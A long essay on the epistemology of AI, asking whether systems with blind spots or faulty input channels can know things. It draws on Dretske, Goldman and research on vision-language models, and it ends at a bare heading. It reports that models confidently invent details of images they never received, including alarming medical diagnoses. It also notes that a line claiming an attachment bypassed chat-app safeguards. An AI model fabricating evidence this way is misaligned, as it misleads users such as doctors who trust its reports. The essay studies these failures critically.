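# Can AI systems know things if they have blind spots and defective input channels?

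## What it would take for an AI system to know something

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, and much of it concerns the difference between knowing something and merely being right about it. Philosophers developed most of its ideas with people in mind. The question arises again for AI systems because they can give correct answers while missing evidence that an ordinary observer would notice immediately. Some have blind spots, which are classes of facts or inputs that a system regularly misses or gets wrong, though it does well elsewhere. Some have a defective input channel. An input channel is the route by which facts about the world reach a system, such as a camera, an image encoder, a search tool or the training data. It is defective when it blocks or distorts signals or adds false ones, so that what the system receives no longer depends properly on the facts.

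Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave AI models questions about pictures without the pictures. One test used MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, answered 456 of them (44%) correctly without the images and 61.5% with them. The models mostly answered as though they had received the pictures, where anyone else would have asked for them. On a separate set of 200 open-ended questions, the leading models of the time confidently described details of the missing pictures in more than 60% of cases on average. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage, and they stress that an answer containing one can be entirely correct.

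A model can answer some questions correctly from their wording, and others from patterns that run through a whole test. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. On questions it had not seen before, it beat every leading model they tried, and human radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to how such models learn. Training penalizes wrong predictions, and the best possible model that ignores the image incurs a larger penalty than the best possible model that uses it. The difference is H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V), the uncertainty about the answer A that the image V removes once the question Q is known. When the question gives the answer away, this difference is close to zero, so training hardly favors the model that uses the image. Ahmed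 and colleagues then trained ten openly available models to decline when the image was blank or wrong. Mirages fell from between 45% and 88% of such cases to between 3% and 18%, so the failure is not a fixed feature of the technology. However, across four training runs of one model, it also refused between 3.5% and 25% of questions whose images were good.

### Truth, justification and luck

Whether GPT-5.1 knew the answers it got right depends on what knowledge requires. Most discussions start from the analysis that a subject knows something only if it is true, the subject believes it, and the subject is justified in believing it. The justification condition is meant to rule out lucky guesses. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that a subject can meet all three conditions and still lack knowledge.

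In an example that goes back to Bertrand Russell, a hallway clock that has always kept good time stops at three in the morning. Someone walks past at exactly three in the afternoon, glances at it and comes to believe that it is three. The belief is true, and the person's grounds for it are as good as people usually have. Still, hardly anyone would say that this person knows the time, since a glance ten minutes later would have produced a false belief held just as confidently. Philosophers therefore also require that the belief not be true by luck, but they still disagree about what "luck" means here.

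The clock is a defective input channel because its hands no longer depend on the time. The missing microscope images are only partly similar, and Asadi and colleagues do not make the comparison. The clock is right by coincidence, but many of the 456 answers were probably not coincidences, because the text contained information about them. The false part was the accompanying account of a slide that nobody had sent.

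Philosophers also disagree about what justification is. Internalists hold that it depends on the reasons, experiences and other beliefs that the subject could consult. Externalists hold that it can depend on facts the subject may be unaware of, especially the reliability of the process that produced the belief, meaning the share of its outputs that are true over a stated range of cases. The two approaches usually agree about people, since someone with good eyesight, for example, also has visual experiences to cite.

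Internalists and externalists can reach different verdicts on the mirages. An internalist finds no grounds for the model's claims, only a description of an image that does not exist. An externalist counts right answers, and 44% is a poor score. But the text-only X-ray model was right more often than radiologists. If accuracy on those questions is all that matters, the model has justification for claims about X-rays it never received. An externalist can accept this, or can reply that accuracy should be measured over a different range of cases, since a high score on one test's questions is little evidence of accuracy on X-rays that arrive without a multiple-choice question.

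*Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?* (Thalmann, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, develops both the internalist and externalist readings for neural networks. The internalist reading calls for confidence levels that match how often the answers are right, backed by checks on the available evidence. The externalist reading treats the network as a belief-forming process whose outputs are warranted only when supported by solid indicators of reliability and a scientific basis.

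### The system, its user and the practice around it

Thalmann's externalist reading places part of the justification outside the machine. So it helps to ask separately whether the system knows something, whether a user knows it by relying on the system, and whether the wider practice of building and checking the system knows it, since the answers can differ.

Suppose a doctor uploads a photograph of a patient's skin, the upload fails without warning, and the model describes a mole and names a diagnosis that happens to be right. Asadi and colleagues warn of failed uploads like this one, though they do not discuss cases where the answer is right by luck. The doctor has relied on the model many times with good results, sees an answer that looks like all the others, and forms a true belief. The doctor is in almost exactly the same position as the person in the hallway who reads the stopped clock.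 A second reader might not help, because, as Ahmed and colleagues point out, whoever checks a model's radiology report has often not seen what the model received.

A user can also know something that the system does not. In *LLMs don't know anything* (2024), Goddu, Noë and Thompson observe that a map does not know the way home, though a traveler who reads it correctly may. They argue that a language model is more like a map or an abacus than like the people who make and use it, and that only those people have knowledge.

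For Thalmann, the network is an instrument whose outputs can carry knowledge within a well-governed process, and the main bearer of competence is the practice that trains, validates and corrects the network. The microscope questions show how such a practice can reveal what a user cannot find out. Asadi and colleagues ran the test without images and learned where many of the right answers came from, which they could not have learned by reading the answers. They then removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without its image. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 61.5% on all 1,042 questions and 15.4% on the 240 that remained. Part of the drop comes from the method, which also removes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck, but the original score was clearly a poor measure of how well the model read slides.

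### Who grants AI knowledge and who denies it

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, are the most willing to attribute knowledge to the AI system itself. They start from the everyday observation that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They add that anything that reliably answers many questions on a topic correctly has knowledge of that topic, and that anything with knowledge has beliefs. They conclude that ChatGPT has both knowledge and beliefs.

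They offer this as an argument from evidence. Correct answers are strong evidence of knowledge unless something else outweighs them, though they do not amount to knowledge themselves. Teachers rely on the same assumption when they set exams. They argue that if Claude, Anthropic's model, did not know that Madrid is the capital of Spain, its success with such questions would look like an unexplained fluke.

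The mirage results challenge that last step. GPT-5.1's success on MicroVQA can be explained without luck or knowledge of what the slides showed, because the questions leak their answers. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the model knows the answers from the text, much as a sharp student can work out exam answers from the phrasing of the questions. That seems fair, but it would still mean that the model's score isn't good evidence of skill at interpreting microscope images.

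A common objection to the view that AI systems can know things is that language models have no senses, so they have no evidence, no justification and no knowledge. Cappelen and Dever answer that a model makes contact with the world through text that is itself in contact with the world. They do not think training consists of telling the model things, since a model understands no English when training starts. In what they call a toy model, they suggest that a language model believes what it is inclined to say, and that the inclination is itself evidence for the belief. They compare this to a speaker who can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical but cannot cite a rule. Long exposure to the language produced that feeling, and the feeling counts as evidence. A model's inclination to name Ulaanbaatar as the capital of Mongolia might count in the same way. Cappelen and Dever leave open whether the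 differences between a speaker's exposure to language and a model's training matter.

They also point out that ChatGPT can give detailed reasons for what it says, for instance that the Velvet Underground influenced punk. The mirages count against this point more directly. The models in that study gave equally fluent reasons that cited pictures they had never received, so fluent reasons are weak evidence of what an answer is based on.

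*Can AI Know?* (2024) defends the narrower conclusion that, on the traditional analysis of knowledge, a system with no conscious experience could know things. The analysis requires truth, belief, justification and the absence of Gettier-style luck, but does not mention experience. Anyone who denies that such a system could have knowledge must therefore add experience to the analysis. This argument shows only that such knowledge is possible. An opponent could also hold that belief itself requires experience, in which case the analysis already includes the requirement implicitly.

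Others divide knowledge into kinds. In a 2024 article, the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L.A. Paul credited language models with "instrumental knowledge". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this term refers to statistical connections that allow useful predictions without the grounded, conceptual understanding that people have. Yildirim and Paul left open whether models might also gain human-like "worldly" knowledge. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that models can acquire tacit knowledge, a notion from the philosopher Martin Davies. Budding treats it as a possible structure behind a model's answers that causes and explains them.

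Goddu and colleagues, replying to Yildirim and Paul's article, reject even the modest version. They argue that a model of something does not become the thing it models, so a system that imitates a writer does not become a writer by doing so. They also argue that prediction is not enough for causal understanding. Someone who watches green, yellow and red light follow one another on a wall can predict the next color without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the sequence, or what would change it. Finally, they argue that language models perform no tasks of their own, so they are not agents and cannot know anything.

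If Goddu and colleagues are right, blind spots are irrelevant to whether an AI system can know things, because even a map with no errors knows nothing. Their traffic-light argument is probably the most open to challenge. It fits a system that only observes and predicts, but it fits less well when a system runs a program, sees it fail and changes it. Their argument about agency does not depend on that difference. Cappelen and Dever would reply to it that being a tool does not show that something is *just* a tool.

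*The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that language models have beliefs but still assesses their outputs as claims to knowledge. If a system without access to the tracking data says a package will arrive on Tuesday, that claim is unjustified whatever happens inside the system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* quotes critics who call it "misguided and downright dangerous" to credit AI with even part of human knowledge, because people will then misjudge the technology's limits. This worry about consequences could be sound even if models know a great deal.

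Much of the disagreement is about whether AI systems have beliefs. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a range of positions. Some hold that ascribing beliefs to a language model is a category error, others that it is a useful fiction, and Cappelen and Dever that models really do have beliefs. The evidence is hard to interpret. Models' answers shift with the phrasing of the prompt, which is hard to reconcile with stable beliefs. Researchers have also looked for beliefs using probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity. Probes that had learned to pick out true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements, but this may reflect the probes more than the models.

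*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defends the moderate view that everyday practice gives people a reason, though one that further evidence could overturn, to ascribe undemanding states such as belief and knowledge to language models, while consciousness calls for more caution. The paper also discusses the trouble language models have had counting the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct view of the letters, so the paper likens the failure to a limit of perception. Such a limit is little evidence of what the model can do with inputs that do reach it, including whether it can count them.

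### What specialists thought in 2024

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked 105 people this question in *Defining Knowledge*. About half were philosophers and just over a third were computer scientists.

| Question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Could they, in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

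The remaining respondents were undecided or found the question unclear. These answers concern the models of 2024 and come from roughly 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, so small differences mean little. The professions differed substantially on the first question, though, and part of that gap may reflect different ideas of knowledge. Among the computer scientists, 52% agreed with a definition that counts any true belief as knowledge, while 49% of the philosophers rejected it. More people in both groups agreed with a definition that requires intellectual virtue, which roughly means reaching the truth because one was aiming at it (62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists).

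Fierro and colleagues give an example in which whether a model knows something depends on the definition of knowledge. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. If knowledge requires a true belief consistent with everything else the system believes, Llama did not know that platypuses are mammals. When asked to explain its answer step by step, it gave a correct explanation and noted that platypuses lack some of the usual features of mammals. Fierro and colleagues conclude that it did know under the justified-true-belief definition.

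No survey will settle whether machines have beliefs, but we can examine blind spots without settling it. We can assume for argument's sake that an AI system can have beliefs, in the undemanding sense that Grzankowski and colleagues defend. (Someone who sides with Goddu and colleagues can ask about the user's beliefs instead.) A blind spot can then prevent knowledge only by undermining justification or by leaving a belief true by luck. It might make the process behind an answer unreliable, or it might leave the answer true but unsafe, where a belief is safe if it could not easily have been false when formed in the same way. It might also hide a defeater, which is something that lowers or removes the justification for a belief. For a model about to describe a slide, the discovery that no image had arrived would have been a defeater.

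## How a system can miss evidence that a normal observer would register

An AI system, like a person, can miss evidence in four ways. The evidence may never arrive, as when an upload fails, or it may arrive distorted. The system may also receive the evidence intact but not encode it, meaning that nothing inside the system depends on whether the fact in question holds. Or it may encode the evidence but not use it in its answer.

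| Failure | A person | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The signal never arrives | The eye has no light receptors where the optic nerve leaves it, and the brain fills the gap | An upload fails and the model describes a picture anyway |
| The signal arrives distorted | Someone reads a clock that runs ten minutes slow | A robot's camera has mud on its lens |
| The signal arrives but the system does not encode it | A color-blind person looks for red berries among green leaves | An image encoder gives two visibly different pictures almost the same code |
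| The system encodes the signal but does not use it | Someone glances around a room of 28 people and cannot say how many there were | A model's internal activity registers a blue banana, but the model answers "yellow" |

The stopped clock in the hallway is an extreme case of distortion.

An answer can look the same whichever failure lies behind it. The failures have different remedies, though, and they may matter differently to knowledge. A system that never received a picture had no visual evidence to ignore, while a system that encoded the picture arguably had the evidence all along. (Whether missing easily available evidence is a malfunction is a separate question.)

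### When a signal carries information

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave an exact account of what it takes for a signal to carry information in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). It adapts the mathematical theory of communication that Claude Shannon developed. A fuel gauge, for example, carries the information that there is gas in the tank only if, given the reading, the probability that there is gas is 1. In general, a signal r carries the information that s is F only if

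P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The second condition ensures that the signal adds to that knowledge. Dretske then defines perceptual knowledge as belief caused by such information.

Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) gives three reasons for the very strict requirement of a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a ball is red (probability 0.91) and that it is heavy (also 0.91), but not that it is both, because the probability of both might be below 0.9. A chain of signals, each copying the last, would also lose information even if every copy met the standard. Finally, any lower threshold would be arbitrary. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red.

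Dretske's point about copying applies to AI systems, although he does not discuss image-reading models. A camera passes a picture to an encoder, the encoder passes a code to a language model, and the language model writes an answer. If each step preserves a fact with probability 0.95, and their errors are independent, the probability that all three steps preserve it is about 0.86.

In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's work, Suppes calls the requirement of probability 1 a mistake, though not one fatal to the general plan. Dretske himself discusses the worry that nothing ever meets this standard. A voltmeter's spring could weaken, the resistance of its leads could change, or a prankster could interfere with it. Dretske replies that any talk of information takes some conditions as fixed, which he calls *channel conditions*. As long as the spring and leads stay stable,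 the needle's position depends on the voltage and carries information about it, even though the spring could have broken. If the mere possibility of a fault ruled this out, no instrument would ever carry information.

Even an unlikely possibility can prevent someone from knowing. Suppose Jimmy has a twin brother, Johnny, who rarely comes home this early. Someone who sees Jimmy come through the door cannot know by looking that it is Jimmy if Johnny is a relevant possibility. Dretske concedes that our choice of which conditions to treat as fixed is partly arbitrary or practical, and argues that our ordinary concept of knowledge has the same feature.

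For an image-reading model, one channel condition is that the picture reaches the model. Dretske's account lets us treat this condition as fixed where uploads practically never fail. Where they sometimes fail without warning, a missing picture is a possibility we can't ignore, like Jimmy's twin. If the model would have described a mole with or without the picture, its description does not carry the information that the patient has a mole, even when the upload works.

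### A working sensor and a stuck one

Communication theory also measures how much a signal reveals about its source on average. This quantity is called mutual information:

I(S;R) = H(S) − H(S|R)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the source S before the signal arrives, and H(S|R) is the average uncertainty that remains once the receiver has the signal R. Both are measured in bits. If the source can be in several states with probabilities p, then H(S) = −Σ p log₂ p.

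Suppose a sensor monitors a freezer door that is shut 90% of the time. Before any reading, the uncertainty about the door's position is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. A working sensor removes all of this uncertainty, but a sensor stuck on "shut" removes none, because its reading is the same when the door is open. For comparison, the table includes a noisy sensor that gives the wrong reading 10% of the time with the door in either position.

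| Sensor | Readings that are right | H(S\|R) | I(S;R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 100% | 0 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Noisy | 90% | 0.26 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Stuck on "shut" | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |

The noisy sensor and the stuck one are right equally often, but only the noisy one provides any information about the door. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether an input channel works. Ahmed and colleagues make the same comparison for pictures in the formula they derived for training, holding the question fixed.

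Dretske warns that such averages do not show what a particular signal reveals. When the noisy sensor reads "shut", the probability that the door is shut rises from 90% to almost 99%. When it reads "open", the probability that the door is open is only 50%. By Dretske's definition, neither reading carries information about the door, although the sensor provides 0.21 bits on average. Someone who agrees with Suppes could accept the "shut" reading as informative but not the "open" reading.

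### When no picture arrives

Researchers can make a similar comparison for a model by removing its picture. *BTS* (2026) describes running a model twice on the same question, once with the picture and once after deleting the image tokens, the units in which the language model receives a picture. Each run gives a probability for every possible next word. If the two sets of probabilities match, the picture made no difference to the model's predictions.

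An answer alone cannot show whether a model used the picture it was given, so *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares whole answers with and without the picture. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) instead alters classic visual illusions and finds that many models keep the same answer, which suggests that they are recalling the well-known version.

When no picture arrives, models can still answer questions about it in detail, and their answers can vary wildly. Asadi and colleagues asked what tissue a nonexistent slide showed. GPT-5 answered kidney, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Three models asked to identify an object in a missing astronomy picture answered Saturn, Mars and the Moon, respectively. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, gave the text of a Texas license plate and a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd, also without any picture.

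The invented diagnoses also lean toward disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases outnumbered them overall. The common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, so the model received misleading testimony as well as no image.

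A missing upload is easier to detect than the blind spot in a human eye, because the model's input contains no image tokens. Models noticed that an image was missing more often in the companies' chat apps than through developer interfaces. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the apps have extra protections, but the words "Number of attachments: 1" were enough to bypass any such safeguards. Telling models to rely on the visual evidence also backfired, and most then described missing pictures in 90% to 100% of cases.

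GPT-5.1 did worse on all three tests Asadi and colleagues tried when they told it that the picture was missing and asked for its best guess than when they left the picture out without saying so. They infer that the model works differently when it treats a picture as present, though they did not examine its internal activity. If this pattern is common, developers who select models by test scores alone may favor models that fail to mention a missing picture.

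### Situations that look the same to the system

A system can also receive a signal but be unable to represent the difference that matters. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving system that learned to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. A street with an ambulance and a street without one look the same to it, so it confidently drives on when it should pull over. More practice in the same simulator could not help, because the system cannot learn different actions for situations that it represents identically.

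Ramakrishnan and colleagues define such a blind spot formally. Several real situations can correspond to one state as the system represents it. Let π(s) be the action that the system has learned for a state s, and let A equal 1 when an action is unacceptable in a real situation and 0 when it is acceptable. Then:

s is a blind spot if A(x, π(s)) = 1 for at least one real situation x that the system represents as s

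A single unacceptable action proves that the state is a blind spot, but no number of acceptable actions proves that it is safe, because the next street that looks the same might have an ambulance on it. The system can therefore make many correct decisions on empty streets without being able to distinguish those streets from ones where the same decision would be dangerous. A human observer faces the same problem with the twins.

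Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose using a helper, human or machine, who can tell the situations apart. The helper either corrects the system as it acts or demonstrates the task. Corrections are usually more informative, because a demonstration shows only that the helper acted differently from the system, and both actions may have been acceptable. The system learns from this feedback to predict which states are probably blind spots, so that it can ask for help there. In two simple games, the method found blind spots better than the alternatives the researchers compared it with.

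The method depends on blind spots correlating with something the system can register. A system that cannot recognize ambulances might still register that a vehicle is unusually large. If nothing it registers correlates with the danger, it has no basis for predicting where the danger lies.

### Simple pictures that models misread

Image encoders can also represent different situations almost identically. In early 2024, many image-reading models relied on CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) collected pairs of pictures that CLIP encodes similarly although people can easily tell them apart, and used them to create questions about nine basic visual patterns. GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, and other systems often answered incorrectly and made up explanations. Patterns that were hard for CLIP also tended to be hard for the complete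 models. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if the encoder were losing the evidence.

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) used even simpler pictures. Its BlindTest has seven tasks, such as counting the points where two lines cross, judging whether two circles overlap, and naming the circled letter in a word. Random guessing would score 24%. Four leading models averaged 58%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%. Models did much better when the shapes were farther apart, and some reached almost 100%.

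Newer models have nearly solved that test. Qwen, the AI team at the Chinese company Alibaba, published scores for several models on BlindTest and on a newer test, BabyVision:

| Model | BlindTest | BabyVision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75.8% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.5% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 79.5% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.9% | 44.6% or 34.8% (Qwen lists two scores) |

Qwen reports that a much smaller Qwen3.5 model, with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), scored 93.7% on BlindTest. So the failures of 2024 were not a permanent limit of this kind of model. How far the improvement extends is less clear, because developers may have trained on similar pictures, and the same Qwen models did much worse on BabyVision.

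*BabyVision* (2026) has 388 questions designed to measure visual skills that do not depend on language. Adults scored 94.1% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, below six-year-olds. Alibaba Cloud later reported scores of 52.3% and 43.3% for the largest Qwen3.5 model. Performance varies widely by task. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% on tracing lines through crossings, where most other models scored zero. The best model scored 20.5% on counting blocks in three-dimensional stacks, while people scored 100%.

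Models from later in 2026 still have blind spots, but how large they look depends on the test. For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students to submit questions that people find easy but leading chatbots had failed in October 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro later answered 66.9% of the questions with images correctly, and GPT-5.5 answered 58.7%. No model exceeded 60% at counting objects in pictures. Because the students chose questions that chatbots had already failed, these scores are weak evidence of how often such failures occur in ordinary use. The benchmark also had only about 43 questions that combined images with text answers.

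A single test score is a poor guide to what a model fails to register, because scores can differ greatly between tests. *SABRE* (2026), which presents a set of tools for automatically generating difficult tests, compares Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores on six sets of questions. The model got 90% on one set of yes/no questions and 22.3% on *SABRE*'s own set, which is meant to expose blind spots and mixes several kinds of question. Part of the gap must come from the format, since guessing gets about half of yes/no questions right.

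### Evidence that models encode but do not use

Some of the models that failed BlindTest had encoded the evidence they needed. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained probes on the image encoders of two small open models, and the probes solved the overlapping-circles and line-crossing tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy. So in those models the encoder had preserved the necessary detail, but the language model had failed to turn it into the right answer. This is consistent with *Eyes Wide Shut?*, because an encoder can lose some details and preserve others.

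*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often each of these failures causes an error. The researchers asked two open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the color, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. Suppose the picture shows a red traffic light and the model answers "green". One probe translates the model's internal activity for each part of the picture into a ranking of words and checks whether "red" ranks above the other colors. A second checks whether the activity reveals where the traffic light is. If both succeed, the researchers count the evidence as encoded. The question cannot influence this activity because these models process the picture before the question.

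By this measure, LLaVA had encoded the evidence in 84.4% of its errors and Qwen in 70.0%. A probe can be fooled, however, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object in each picture and counted how often the probe then found no evidence. They assumed that the probe would come up empty at least that often if the evidence were truly missing. It follows that:

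share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − (share of errors where the probe finds nothing) / (the same share after adding noise)

The probe found nothing in 15.6% of LLaVA's errors. The lower bound on the share of errors caused by unused evidence was 77.5%, which implies that the probe found nothing in about 69% after noise was added, since 1 − 0.156/0.69 is roughly 0.775. The lower bound for Qwen was 61.0%. These results cover only two small models and three simple properties, but unused evidence was the main cause of error even at the lower bounds.

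They also tried to make the models use the evidence by increasing the attention each model gives to the relevant part of the picture. This corrected 25.2% of errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% where it had not, a difference that supports their diagnosis. However, about three-quarters of the errors with encoded evidence remained, so evidence that a probe can find may still be hard for the model to use.

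Probe results generally call for caution because a probe might itself work out something from the internal activity that the model never had in usable form. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) notes that researchers should compare a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on control tasks, which show how much the probe can learn by itself. The evidence that the model can use the information is stronger if changing the internal activity changes the answer.

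In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten open models pictures of objects with altered colors, such as a blue banana. The models sometimes favored the pictured color and sometimes the object's usual color. Probes could detect the pictured color in the models' early layers almost equally well in both cases. How strongly a model encoded the color only weakly predicted whether it would answer correctly (a correlation of 0.198). The margin between the two candidate answers in the final layer was a much better predictor (0.847).

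The researchers then took the models' internal activity for the ordinary yellow banana and inserted it while the models processed the blue one. In the nine models tested this way, 60% to 84% of answers switched from the color in the picture to the usual color. Replacing only the activity for the picture had almost the same effect in most models, while replacing only the activity for the text had almost none. The encoded color therefore influences answers, but the model's association of bananas with yellow can override it. Larger models usually favored the color in the picture more often. The 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL2 did so in 58% of cases, and the 26-billion-parameter version in 87%.

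Dretske's account explains why encoded evidence is not enough for knowledge. In the crowded room example, the person's visual experience contains the information that there are 28 people, but the person does not form that belief. In another example, a friend has agreed to give three quick knocks, pause, and knock three times more. The listener hears this signal but would have concluded from any knock that the friend had arrived. If other people might knock, the listener does not know that it is the friend, because the pattern of the knocks did not produce the belief.

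If a model answers "yellow" whatever color the banana in a picture is, its answer will be true when the banana is yellow. But the picture will not be the reason for the answer, even if the model's internal activity encodes the right color. The model might still know that bananas are usually yellow, but it would not know from the picture that this one is.

### Limits of input and limits of competence

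These experiments don't establish what a failure shows about a system's abilities. Cognitive scientists distinguish between competence, which is what a system can do, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. For example, someone with excellent eyesight may fail an eye test in a dark room. In his 2020 paper *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone asks when an odd machine failure reflects a deep difference in capacity and when it is only superficial.

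One way to test whether a system fails because of poor input is to improve the input and change nothing else in the system. On the BlindTest task of counting overlapping circles, Claude 3 Sonnet's score rose by 63 percentage points when Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues simplified the pictures. So the model could count circles, and its low score on the original pictures came mostly from trouble with shapes that were close together.

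Whether that trouble is a limit of input depends on what we count as the system. If an encoder represents two pictures the same way, the language model behind it cannot tell them apart, as with the letters in "strawberry". But users rely on the encoder and the language model together. If the combined system fails to use information that the encoder preserved, it lacks competence at that task, even if each part works well by itself. We usually want to know whether the combined system knows what it says, so the failures that Veikherman and colleagues found count against it more than a broken camera would.

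Repairing the input can also reveal a hidden lack of competence. If engineers gave the self-driving system from the simulator a reliable ambulance detector, it would still not pull over, because it never had the chance to learn how to respond to ambulances. The outlook is more hopeful for missing pictures, which the same underlying models notice more often in chat apps. Ahmed and colleagues also trained models to decline to answer in most such cases. Both results suggest that models can often detect that a picture is missing, and that how developers train and deploy them affects whether they report it.

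Models also need to be compared with what people can actually do. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging machines by an exaggerated idea of human abilities. A model that miscounts the people in a crowded room from a brief view may have missed nothing that an ordinary person would have caught. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues cite 100% human accuracy on BlindTest, but they expected that figure rather than measuring it. The BabyVision researchers did test people, and adults scored 94.1%, so their test is better evidence that models miss things an ordinary observer would register.

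## What a system can know outside its blind spot

A model that miscounts overlapping circles may still name the animal in a photograph correctly. Someone could argue that it does not know what the animal is, because the same network gives both answers and the network is evidently faulty. The argument has three premises:

1. A system knows something only if a reliable process produced its belief.
2. A single process, the operation of the whole system, produces all of the system's beliefs.
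3. A process that regularly goes wrong on some class of inputs is not reliable.

If all three are true, a system with a blind spot knows nothing, even about matters far from the blind spot.

Color blindness is a counterexample. Someone who cannot tell red from green surely knows that a table is round when looking at it in good light, despite regularly misjudging the color of berries. The easier explanation is that a reliable process need not do well on every class of inputs. People with perfect color vision also fall for visual illusions and miscount crowds, and if one weakness made vision unreliable, nobody would know anything by looking. The alternative is to say that different processes produce beliefs about shape and color, but this requires some way of counting processes, since the same eyes and brain perform both tasks. The easier explanation also works for a neural network, however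 tightly its parts are connected.

Color blindness can cause mistakes about shapes. Opticians test color vision with plates of colored dots on which a numeral differs from its background only in color, and a color-blind person may wrongly conclude that such a plate shows no numeral. So a blind spot can affect beliefs about other subjects, but only when those beliefs depend on something the person or system misses. A color-blind person can still see the outline of the table because it doesn't depend on color in this way.

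### Which process counts

The premise that knowledge needs a reliable process comes from process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in the 1979 paper *What Is Justified Belief?* Goldman observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization produce unjustified beliefs, while good perception, memory and sound reasoning produce justified ones. Goldman's explanation was that the good processes usually produce true beliefs and the bad ones often produce false ones. On this view, a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. Goldman added a condition about other processes the subject could have used, to account for defeat. The theory does not require perfect reliability, and Goldman left vague how reliable a process must be because the ordinary idea of justification is vague too.

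Goldman treated reasoning differently from perception because reasoning starts from beliefs the subject already has. Even flawless reasoning often leads to false conclusions when those beliefs are false. He therefore required only that reasoning be *conditionally* reliable, meaning that it usually leads to true conclusions when the starting beliefs are true. A conclusion is justified if the reasoning is conditionally reliable and the starting beliefs were justified.

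The distinction roughly fits a language model that works from an image encoder's output, though Goldman was not writing about AI. The language model may draw sensible conclusions from the code it receives, but they are unjustified if the encoder gives different pictures the same code. This problem affects only answers that rely on the encoder, so it doesn't matter when the model names the capital of France from memory.

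Earl Conee and Richard Feldman developed the best-known objection to reliabilism in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). A single event produces one belief, which is either true or false, so only a type of process can be right 90% of the time. But every event belongs to many types. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree nearby. This is a case of vision, of vision in daylight, and of identifying a tree by its leaves, and these types may differ in reliability. Conee and Feldman argue that we can't use reliabilism to judge Smith's belief until its defenders say which type counts. They also ask for a principled choice, since otherwise a reliabilist could pick whichever type gives the desired answer.

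Demin and Frolov (2022), in *Machines and Human Epistemology*, apply the problem to neural networks. They think such networks can have beliefs in a weak sense, and that reliability is the one further requirement of knowledge that a machine can already meet on some tasks. It therefore matters what the reliability is measured over. A system that knows there is a cat in a picture should also get ten similar pictures right, but it need not recognize cats in total darkness or in outer space. "Recognizing objects" is too broad a description of its ability, since no system does that reliably in general, and "recognizing the cat in this picture at this moment" is too narrow, since any process that gave the right answer would then count as reliable, even if it was right by coincidence.

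Demin and Frolov consider a practical solution, which requires a machine to be right often enough in the situations it was built for. They object that passing this test would show that the machine is useful, but not whether it knows anything. They also suggest that the problem is harder for machines than for people, because machine abilities are more specialized. A small change from the expected scene that a person would hardly notice can make a network fail, even if it otherwise outperforms people.

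### A classifier with three accuracy figures

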